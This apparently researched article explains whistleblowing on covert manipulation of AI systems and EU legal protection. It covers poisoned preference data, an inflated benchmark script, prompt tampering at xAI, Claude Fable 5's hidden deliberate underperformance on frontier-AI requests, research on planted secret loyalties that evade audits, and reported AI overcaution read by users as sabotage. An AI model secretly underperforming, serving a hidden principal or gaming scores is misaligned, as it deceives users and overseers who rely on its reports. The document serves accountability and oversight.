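# Whistleblowing on covert manipulation of AI systems in research institutes: reporting channels, European legal protection and independent audit

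## How AI systems are trained and scored, and what whistleblowing is

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing by people who learn of it through their work. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, the wrongdoing may be covert manipulation, which is an intentional change to an AI system, or to how people score it, that someone hides from those entitled to know. Somebody might slip altered examples into the data from which a system learns, or leave awkward questions out of a test. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a summary from a US think tank, uses "integrity" for the opposite condition, in which a system is free of secret or unauthorised modifications. Outsiders can rarely see such a change, so exposing it depends largely on whether insiders speak up and what happens to them when they do. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report certain breaches of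 EU law, and the AI Act of 2024 places duties on those who release AI systems.

### From raw data to a working system

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly the units of a network act on one another. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers during training. The model makes a prediction, the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats until the predictions improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides the work into stages, which different organisations sometimes carry out.

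Developers start by collecting data. They copy text from the internet, license it from vendors or pay people to produce it, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS lead the development of Apertus, a family of models whose data, code and weights are all published. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in over 1,000 languages. Strangers wrote almost all of this text, and there is too much of it for staff to read, so developers rely on software to filter it.

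Pretraining on this material produces a fluent base model, which according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is generally not yet suited to practical use. For the largest models this stage takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, so smaller institutes often start from a base model that somebody else has trained. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) describes the usual cycle of AI research: a group downloads code, models and data, adapts and tests them, publishes a paper, and uploads its own versions. The next group downloads those versions, so a hidden change can spread from one group to another.

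Further training then teaches the base model to answer questions. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions paired with good answers. Developers then usually train it on human preferences, the step that matters most for what follows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the standard procedure. The model writes several answers to the same question and people compare them. The simplest preference record contains the question, two answers and which one the person preferred, but it may not show how strong the preference was. Developers use these records to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with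 a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

An altered preference record therefore affects the language model indirectly, by changing what the reward model treats as a good answer. Some methods skip the reward model. Xu and colleagues, for example, used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model directly from the preference pairs. Preference training can have large effects. In OpenAI's early InstructGPT work, people preferred the answers of models trained on preferences to those of much larger base models.

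Developers often get preference data from outside. They can hire an annotation firm, whose workers compare the answers. In France, the government runs an arena, a website where members of the public put questions to two models and pick the better answer. *compar:IA* (2026) describes how the site collects French-language preference data. A language model can also act as the judge, which is cheaper at scale, but the resulting records may inherit its biases. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues used judge models with written rubrics and released the preference pairs for others to examine. Developers keep updating the data and the reward models, so a supplier may deliver many batches over the life of one model.

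The organisation running a chatbot normally gives the trained model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the software places before each user's message. These instructions might set the tone, forbid certain topics or specify which products the model should recommend. Anyone who can edit them can change the model's behaviour in every conversation without changing its weights. An AI system consists of the model, its instructions, any filters and the interface, and the company that assembles it may be different from the one that trained the model.

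### How a model is scored

Developers score a model's output to report how good the model is and to decide which outputs training should reward. In both cases, the grader that assigns the score may be a person, another model, or a short program that compares the output with a stored answer.

Developers mostly report a model's performance using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. The score is typically the share of tasks that the model gets right. Xu and colleagues, for example, are summarising benchmark results when they write that their smaller model leads fully open models of its class on knowledge and instruction following. A reader choosing between models may look at little besides these scores.

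Benchmark scores can mislead without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives one cause as contamination, in which test questions or copies of them get into the training data, so the model is in effect tested on material it has already seen. Developers try to remove the overlap. Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to how a system will perform in ordinary use. Because innocent explanations are common, an odd score is weak evidence of manipulation.

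During training, the score is the reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) defines the goal as adjusting the weights to raise the average reward over the model's answers. The reward may come from a reward model, as above, or from a rule that checks an answer against a reference, which suits arithmetic and computer code. An error in the grader that supplies the reward changes the model itself, because training pushes it towards whatever answers the grader scores highly, while an error in a benchmark's grader gives readers a false picture of the model without changing it.

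Outsiders also play a large part in scoring. Researchers elsewhere write most benchmarks, and many institutes run them with shared software. The Apertus developers, for instance, keep their own copy of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program that began at the non-profit EleutherAI. An institute can also pay a contractor to write the scoring script or run the whole test.

### Four kinds of research institute

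The setting affects who can discover a change and who has power over that person. In a university group, a professor or group leader typically directs a few doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, many of them on fixed-term contracts, and has a strong say in whether they stay and what they publish. A public institute, such as Inria in France, is a separate research body that the state sets up or largely funds. It usually has managers and legal staff outside the individual group. Non-profits depend on donations, grants and often volunteers. One example is LAION, a German association known for publishing training datasets.

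A company research unit belongs to a business that may sell what the unit makes. Its work is hard to separate clearly from academic science. Wernick and Meding point out that units at firms like Google and Meta do research similar to a university's, though sometimes with the aim of developing a product. The difference matters legally because the AI Act has one exemption for scientific research and another for product development before release.

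Large projects mix these types. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), which describes the language model Soofi S, lists twelve affiliations, including two Fraunhofer institutes, the German AI research centre DFKI, several universities, the companies ellamind and Merantix Momentum, and an industry association. Someone working on a project like this could easily find a change that a person at another organisation made, and might not know whose reporting procedure to use.

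### What whistleblowing is

*Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) supplied the definition that scholars cite most. It defines whistleblowing as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014), a recommendation to member states by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, focuses on the public interest. It defines a whistleblower as anyone who, through a working relationship, reports or discloses something that threatens or harms the public interest. A report may go to the person's own organisation or to an outside authority, while a disclosure makes the information public.

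So telling one's employer counts as whistleblowing. Jubb, in *Whistleblowing* (1999), argued for a narrower meaning, a dissenting act of public accusation against an organisation. That would leave out most of what people with concerns do. *Checkmate to Corruption* (Vandekerckhove, Phillips and colleagues, 2016), a report for the union federation Public Services International, cites research from Australia, the United States and Norway in which fewer than 10% of whistleblowers went outside their organisation. The wider meaning also fits European law better, since the Whistleblower Directive covers both internal and external reports.

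An ordinary bug report differs from whistleblowing because it asks for a repair and need not involve any wrongdoing. For example, a researcher may notice that a script skips some questions because of a typing error and tell the colleague who maintains it. Bommasani and colleagues likewise treat whistleblower protection separately from arrangements for outside testers to disclose flaws and for companies or users to report incidents after release. But if the maintainer left the questions out on purpose, or a manager learns of the error and decides to conceal it, a report of those facts is a report of wrongdoing. The person who first notices the gap often cannot tell whether it involves wrongdoing.

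Vandekerckhove and colleagues reserve the word whistleblower for insiders, and they base the case for special protection on the imbalance of power at work. A customer who suspects that a chatbot is steering people towards one brand is an outsider, who can complain to the developer, a regulator or a newspaper, but whose job the developer does not control. Vandekerckhove and colleagues count contractors, volunteers and board members as insiders. Edward Snowden, who disclosed surveillance by the US National Security Agency, therefore qualifies even though he worked for one of its contractors. By the same reasoning, a worker at an annotation firm could blow the whistle on the institute that the firm supplies. An employee with a purely personal grievance, over pay for instance, is an insider but usually not a whistleblower.

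A leak is an unauthorised release of information, usually to the media, and it can concern anything. Whistleblowing, according to Fasterling and Lewis (2014) in *Leaks, legislation and freedom of speech*, is usually about malpractice or illegal acts. Brown explains in *Weeding out WikiLeaks (and why it won't work)* that the two overlap but are not the same. Leaked papers may be politically sensitive without revealing wrongdoing, and reporting wrongdoing to a regulator is whistleblowing but not a leak. Someone who posts an institute's unreleased weights online because they want everyone to have them is leaking. Someone who gives a journalist records that prove manipulation is probably doing both. The distinction matters because Fasterling and Lewis found that the law rarely protects leaking and often forbids it.

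A report can count as whistleblowing whether or not it is anonymous. The Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2015), a short guide for governments, recognises three kinds: open whistleblowing; confidential whistleblowing, in which the recipient knows the person's name but keeps it private; and anonymous whistleblowing, in which nobody knows the source.

### The institute example

The following case is invented. The institute, the firm and the people in it do not exist.

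A public research institute in an EU country, with 300 staff, publishes an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. An annotation firm supplied 1,000,000 preference records to train the model. Someone altered 250 of them, one in every 4,000, to favour one company's products. We assume for this example that this is enough to change the model's advice.

The same firm wrote the script that scores the model on a test of 1,000 questions. The script drops 50 questions that the model gets wrong. If the model answers 760 questions correctly, its true score is 76%, but the script divides 760 by 950 and returns 80%. Dividing by 950 instead of 1,000 inflates the score by about 5% of its true value, however many questions the model gets right.

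A postdoctoral researcher at the institute finds both changes and raises them with the group leader, who already knew about them and tells the researcher to stay quiet. The example does not specify who at the firm made the changes or whether the favoured company was involved.

The researcher is an insider, and the group leader's prior knowledge makes this more than a bug report. The Council of Europe lists harm to the users of a service as an example of harm to the public interest, so under its definition the conversation with the group leader was already whistleblowing. Whether EU law treats the two changes as reportable breaches is a separate question. Outsiders would have had trouble finding either change, because developers of open-weight models typically withhold the training data and code, as Xu and colleagues note. A person who downloads this model would normally have neither the preference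 records nor the script. The institute also cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

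## What counts as covert manipulation of an AI system

A change to an AI system, or to the way people score it, is covert manipulation if it is deliberate, alters the system's behaviour or reported results, and is hidden from someone entitled to know. Such a change can still be lawful. Engineers can often measure its effect, but establishing intention usually takes an investigation with access to messages and edit histories. Whether someone is entitled to know depends on job duties, contracts, laws and public promises.

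### Intention

Honest mistakes do not meet the condition of intention, but they can look very much like manipulation. In the institute example, the scoring script drops 50 questions, all of which the model gets wrong. Chance cannot explain this, because the model gets 240 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and if a bug dropped 50 at random, the probability that all of them came from those 240 would be less than one in 10³².

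A careless rule could explain it, though. The programmer may have written the script to skip any answer it could not parse, perhaps because the model wrote a paragraph instead of a single letter. Such answers would normally count as wrong, so the script would unintentionally drop only failures. Somebody would have to check the 50 answers, the script's edit history and the firm's internal messages about it to distinguish carelessness from manipulation. The postdoctoral researcher can probably see the answers but not the messages. An internal inquiry, a research misconduct committee or a court would have to decide what the programmer intended.

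An innocent error can also become manipulation later, if the group leader knows that the script inflates the score and publishes 80% anyway.

Behaviour that training can produce without anyone planning it also fails the condition. *How do secret loyalties differ*, an essay on hidden motives in AI systems, separates loyalties that a person inserts into a model from motives that arise accidentally, for example because the model has misinterpreted a concept. Staff who notice an accidental flaw and keep quiet may be doing something wrong, but they have not manipulated the model. Deleting the test questions that expose the flaw would count as manipulation, because it changes how they score the model.

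### Effect

An attempt that changes nothing is not manipulation in this sense, even if it is misconduct. For example, altered preference records do not affect the model if a filter removes them before training. A secret payment to a benchmark's makers does not by itself change the benchmark, but it is a good reason to check the questions and the marking.

Checking a score is usually easier than checking training data. Anyone with the script and the model's answers can restore the 50 questions and get 76%. To find out whether the 250 altered records changed the model's advice, the institute would ideally train it once with them and once without them, then ask both versions for product recommendations. It would have to repeat this a few times because training is partly random, and two runs on identical data can differ. Many groups could not afford that. A researcher may therefore be certain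 that someone altered the records without knowing whether it made any difference. An honest report would then describe the alteration and state that its effect is unknown.

The effect does not have to be large or frequent. A change that affects one answer in several thousand still counts, and it may matter a great deal to the person who receives that answer.

### Concealment

Whether a change to an AI system counts as covert manipulation depends on whether someone kept it from a person with a claim to know about it. Confidentiality alone is not enough, since AI developers keep many things confidential. Staff who review changes have such a claim because they need the information to do their job. A funder may have one under a grant agreement, and a regulator under a statute. Readers of a published score have a claim based on what the institute has told them, so if it describes a test of 1,000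 questions, they can expect the result on all 1,000. Someone with no connection to the system has no obvious right to read every instruction in it.

A change can still be covert when one person knows about it. The group leader in the example knew about both changes, but that does not help the institute's director, its funder or the people who download the model. The group leader had no authority to waive their claims.

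Disclosed security experiments do not count as covert manipulation. Researchers who want to learn how to detect hidden behaviour often plant it themselves. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to favour a chosen party under particular conditions, and auditing methods struggled to detect this behaviour. The change was intentional and effective, but they published what they had done. A team may also withhold from its testers which model was altered, because the testers know they are taking part in a test. Uploading the same model without labelling it as altered would be covert manipulation if another group then built on it.

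### The ByteDance intern

In the best-known accusation of sabotage inside an AI research group, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, alleges that a doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, tampered with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were shared. The company dismissed him that August. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance said the tampering interfered with a research project in its commercialisation technology team but did not affect its official projects or other business.

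The size of the damage is disputed. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) puts it at $10 million. The South China Morning Post reported rumours on Chinese social media of more than 8,000 disrupted graphics processors and losses in the tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called exaggerated. In November 2024 the company sued Tian in a Beijing district court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Companies in China often sue employees, but Insurance Journal (2024) described a suit against an intern, and for such a large sum, as unusual.

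Tian repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern for interfering with the code and reported the alleged defamation to the police, according to a source in Yicai Global's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins global AI paper award*. Days after news of the lawsuit broke, a paper he had co-written won an award from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. The paper presents a method for generating images, and Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024) reports that ByteDance's commercial technology department produced it with Peking University. The award has no bearing on whether he tampered with anything. None of these outlets reports a ruling, so the sabotage has to be treated as an allegation.

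If ByteDance is right, the case meets all three conditions. Nobody gained hidden influence over the public, but sabotage that only makes training fail still alters a system's behaviour, and colleagues who do not know about it may spend weeks looking for a fault in their own work. If Tian is right, someone else was responsible, but the case may well still meet the conditions. The definition does not depend on who made the change. This matters for anyone thinking of reporting, because the evidence that someone altered a system can be strong while the evidence about who did it is weak, and naming the wrong person could seriously harm them.

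### The changes to Grok's instructions

ByteDance says that an intern deceived his team. In May 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok, a chatbot already in public use that replies to posts on the social network X. For a few hours on May 14, Grok repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that one of these questions came from a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics.

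xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, there had been an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also admitted that the change had bypassed its existing review of prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported, and it promised further checks on its employees. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

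This was the second such explanation in about three months. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Grok had meanwhile questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and xAI did not at first make clear whether the May 14 change was the cause. Even when a change and its timing are known, it can be hard to tell which odd answers it caused.

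According to xAI, somebody deliberately altered Grok's behaviour and hid the change from the reviewers who should have approved it. If this is accurate, it was covert manipulation, even though the results were extremely conspicuous. Whether a change is covert depends on who does not know about it, and its results may still be obvious to millions of people. However, the account comes only from xAI. Outsiders could see what Grok wrote, but they could not check whether anyone in charge had approved the new instruction.

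After the incident, the company posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This lets outsiders spot later changes if the published prompts are the ones Grok uses.

If a manager at xAI had approved the instruction, the reviewers would have had fewer objections, but users still would not have known about it. A year later, people argued publicly about whether a company can covertly manipulate its own product in this way with full internal approval.

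### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, a US AI company, released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety, described restrictions on several kinds of request. When a user asked for certain help with cybersecurity or biology, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would see a notice. When a request was aimed at developing frontier (the most advanced) language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively than it could, and the user would not be told. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, had copied out the original. The affected work included designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the prompt or by adjusting the model itself while it ran. The company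 estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic gave reasons both for the limit and for hiding it. Its revised *System Card* (2026) explains that the company worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company expected the limit to stop the people most willing to ignore that ban.

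Anthropic gave a practical reason for the secrecy in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced after the reversal. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one, it said, could be narrower, ship sooner and catch few innocent requests by mistake.

People objected quickly, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". He was milder about the visible filters, writing in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in his newsletter Interconnects, that they could frustrate users but were within Anthropic's power. Others objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, told followers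 that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's attempts, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the limit strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the most detailed criticism and also sets out Anthropic's case. Many attacks on safeguards work by trying repeatedly and learning from each refusal, so removing visible refusals probably does make these attacks harder. But then it is puzzling that Anthropic did not also use silent safeguards against cyberattacks, which seem more dangerous. The essay also argues that silent safeguards harm honest users. When people can see that a filter has wrongly stopped them, they complain, and the company improves the filter. They cannot complain about a silent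 filter, and nobody outside would notice if the company gradually widened it. Safety researchers whose work resembles frontier development could not tell whether they were getting the model's best answers, and the essay's author and many of the author's friends in the field became very reluctant to use the model.

Anthropic backed down almost immediately. An article Fortune first published on June 10 quotes the company apologizing for having "made the wrong tradeoff", and on June 11 Anthropic revised the system card. It now visibly redirects requests that trigger this filter to an Opus model. If they come from a customer's own software, it blocks them by default and gives a reason. The visible version seems to catch more innocent requests. One user commented on the essay that the filter had moved them to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a published paper. They said the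 work was good and they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

Anthropic deliberately designed the safeguard to make answers worse. The disagreement is about whether it was concealed. In the company's favour, it had disclosed the safeguard publicly in a passage anyone could read. Regulators, journalists and competitors did not need a leak to learn of it, and an employee who went to a newspaper on June 9 would have had no secret safeguard to reveal. Another commenter on the essay observed that Anthropic could easily have done the same thing without disclosing it.

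However, a public notice is of limited use to people who cannot tell whether it applies to them. The statement was on page 13 of the system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The launch announcement omitted this area from its list of those the filters covered, and promised that users would be informed whenever a filter sent them to Opus 4.8. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, adds that the safeguard plausibly contradicted Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short.

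The critics have the better argument about users. Patients in a drug trial do not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but they agree to that before the trial starts. Most users of Fable 5 had made no such agreement, and the announcement gave them reason to expect a notice. So although the safeguard was open towards the public and the authorities, it was covert towards the people whose answers it weakened. A potential whistleblower therefore has to ask who is unaware of the manipulation and whether they had a right to know.

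Forethought is more worried about changes of this type that a company never discloses. Someone could apply them to one political party or even one person, then quickly switch them off, without changing the model's training. Forethought suggests that companies promise not to make such undisclosed changes, and that it should then be reasonable for employees to blow the whistle on a breach.

In November 2026, users again accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Pearl (2026) reported in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that Anthropic denied training it to do so and attributed some of the complaints to the model's over-attachment to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. If so, nobody intended the behaviour behind those complaints.

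### Secret loyalties

Fable 5's hidden limit made a model less useful, but a hidden change can also make a model serve someone's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state, a company or an executive at the firm that built the model. Their summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, makes explicit that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, and adds "other affected parties" to those who should have been told.

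Such loyalties vary in how often they operate and how much the model decides for itself. A loyalty may stay dormant until a particular word or signal appears, or the model may look for an opportunity in every conversation. The model may always do one fixed thing, such as inserting a particular flaw into code, or it may choose whatever would help the principal most in the circumstances. Researchers, including Lamerton and Roger, have built the narrow kind. Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether current methods can produce the broader kinds.

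Kwon and colleagues give no confirmed example of a deliberate secret loyalty in a widely used model. Their nearest example is Grok 4, which was found in July 2025 to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it an unintended result of information the model had about its origin. If so, it was neither a secret loyalty nor covert manipulation. Kwon and colleagues use the case to illustrate what undisclosed favouritism can look like, whether intended or not. A user would have seen the same answers in both cases.

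Disclosure makes a large practical difference. Kwon and colleagues think regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that the developer openly documents, while a secret one is designed to avoid all three. The Fable 5 affair fits that view fairly well, since critics found the restriction only because a published document disclosed it, and Anthropic changed it within days.

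The definition is less clear about partial disclosure. If the annotation firm in the institute example had told only the group leader that its records favoured one company, it would make little sense to say that the secrecy had ended, because the auditors and users would still not know.

Apart from that, the 250 altered records fit the concept closely. The loyalty is narrow, since it matters only when a user asks about something the company sells. The company need not have asked for it or known about it, because the definition requires only that someone intentionally made the model serve the company's interests. The scoring script creates no secret loyalty because it gives no outside party any influence over the model's answers, but it is still covert manipulation if the firm dropped the 50 questions on purpose.

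## When a hidden alteration is a reportable breach of EU law

EU law has no general rule against covertly manipulating an AI system. The Whistleblower Directive protects someone who reports a hidden change only if the change also breaks a rule that the Directive covers or defeats that rule's purpose. A false test score may therefore be a reportable breach in a grant report but not in a laboratory notebook.

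### What the Directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects only people who report certain breaches of Union law. Article 2 covers breaches in these areas: public procurement, financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food and animal health, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security. An annex names the individual laws. Article 2 also covers breaches that affect the EU's financial interests and breaches of internal market rules, such as those on competition and state aid. Research integrity is not on the list, so the Directive does not protect somebody who reports a colleague for fabricating results unless the fabrication also breaks a listed law. Member states may extend protection to other areas.

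Under Article 5, a breach is an act or omission that is unlawful under these rules or that defeats their object or purpose. Suppose a university hands a model to a company as a "research collaboration" when both know that the company will run it in a product. Every document might fit an exemption for research, but the arrangement would defeat the purpose of the rules on products. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for people working in AI, count such attempts to get round the law as reportable. However, the wording about purpose applies only to rules already on the list, so it cannot add new subjects.

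The Directive covers reasonable suspicions, as well as proven violations, about breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen, and about attempts to conceal them. The breach may be in the person's own organisation or in another that the person deals with through work, so the postdoctoral researcher in the institute example could report the annotation firm as well as the institute. The group leader's order to stay quiet can also be reported, but only if it hides a breach.

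### How the AI Act came under the Directive

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the article on its page *Article 87*.

The Directive's own annex may not list the AI Act. The EU's consolidated text of December 2024 incorporates changes from six later laws, including those on digital markets and crypto-assets, but not from the AI Act. This should not matter at EU level, since one act can extend another without changing its text, and a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state. But the Directive works through national laws, and each may contain its own list of the acts it covers. If that list omits the AI Act, a court would have to decide whether Article 87 fills the gap. Koivula and Koch warned before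 the change that some countries might lag behind.

Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. Until then, the Directive's protection against retaliation would not automatically apply to reports of AI Act infringements, according to the Commission's explanation in eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A report could still qualify if it also concerned a listed subject such as data protection. Under the wording of Article 87, protection seems to depend on the date of the report rather than the date of the infringement. If so, a person who reports in December 2026 that a provider broke a duty in March should be protected, provided the duty already applied in March.

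All this helps only if the conduct infringes the AI Act, and much research falls outside it.

### The research exemptions

The AI Act's duties mostly begin when a provider places an AI system or model on the market or puts a system into service. Placing it on the market means first supplying it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use to a deployer (the person or organisation that will use it), or starting to use it in-house for its intended purpose. Article 2(1), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers of AI systems in either case, but to providers of general-purpose AI models only when they place a model on the market.

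Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, together with their output, if they were specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that this does not cover a commercial tool that a laboratory uses only for research, because the tool was not developed specifically for research. It adds that it is unclear what happens when a team builds a system for practical use and later redirects it entirely to research.

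The drug industry favours a more generous reading. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European industry federation EFPIA argues that AI "used solely for the purpose of medicines R&D" is exempt. That argument is based only on how a system is used, although the Act also mentions the purpose for which it was developed. It also assumes that all research on medicines is scientific. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, deals separately with "product-oriented" research, and much work on a new medicine is meant to end in a product.

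Article 2(8) separately exempts product-oriented research, testing and development before a provider releases a system or model or puts it into service, so a company can rely on it while building something to sell. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, a paper on medical AI, calls this the development-phase exemption and quotes its limits: developers must still obey other Union law, and testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. Recital 25, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards. Secretly altering an experiment violates those standards but does not infringe the AI Act, because a recital explains a law without creating duties.

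#### Use inside the organisation

An organisation can use a model extensively without anyone outside seeing it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) concludes that the Act often covers such use. Putting into service includes a provider's own use, and the definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the organisation. On this view, Article 2(8) exempts only activity before any deployment, internal or external. After that, only a system built and run exclusively for scientific research is exempt.

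Pistillo borrows the distinction between scientific and product-oriented research from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. Pistillo derives two tests from this, scale and purpose. Training a small model to study how hidden behaviour arises would be scientific, whereas using AI to run the provider's graphics processors more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo concedes that scale is a doubtful test, because CERN's particle accelerator is enormous but purely scientific. In EU data protection law, "scientific research" also covers applied and privately funded work. Purpose seems the better test, although a discovery made out of curiosity may be used in a product a year later.

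In discussing the exemptions, Wernick and Meding worry about academics who cannot afford compliance, while Pistillo is mainly concerned with powerful models that companies keep to themselves. Both read Article 2(6) narrowly. For Wernick and Meding, it covers a system that a group develops for its own scientific research or gives directly to a research collaborator. They would probably agree with Pistillo that a university model used only in experiments is exempt. They are more likely to disagree about company research units. Wernick and Meding cite commentators who accept that a unit like Google Health could sometimes count as scientific, whereas Pistillo's reading would deny the exemption to any tool there that helps to develop products.

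The Act applies to providers of general-purpose models only when they place a model on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, under which a provider who builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption would cover a model that sorts an institute's old files, but not one that ranks its job applicants.

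#### Publishing the weights

For most academic groups, the difficulty arises at publication. Wernick and Meding observe that Article 2(6) mentions putting into service but not placing on the market, and that Article 2(8) applies only until release. Uploading a model to a public repository could therefore end both exemptions, even if the download is free and conferences encourage researchers to share their models this way.

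Wernick and Meding consider several objections to applying the AI Act to research. One is that EU law protects the freedom of science. Another is that the Act is partly a product safety law, and research is not an industrial product. The strongest is that publishing a model alongside a paper is not a "commercial activity". Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, this depends on circumstances such as how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions. Non-profits can act commercially, though a charity's occasional supplies normally do not count. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act uses the term very broadly and includes professional activity, since it exempts people who use AI for non-professional purposes. This reply is not conclusive, because exempting hobbyists does not show that everything a professional gives away is commercial. An institute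 that posts one model with one paper has a fair argument for staying outside the Act, but the argument is much weaker for an institute that issues regular versions with industrial partners.

By December 2026, the Commission seems not to have published final guidelines on the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) of the AI Act. It had announced in December 2025 that it would develop a series of AI Act guidelines the following year, as MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported. The Commission's text, reposted in European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, acknowledges that people want clearer guidance on these exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and product development. This uncertainty is less risky for a whistleblower than for a provider, because the Directive requires only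 that the whistleblower had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several paragraphs of Article 2 but left both research exemptions as they were. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and systems that form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The duties of general-purpose model providers kept their dates, and EUbusiness notes that the Commission gained its powers to enforce them in August 2026.

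| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including Article 87 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
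| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

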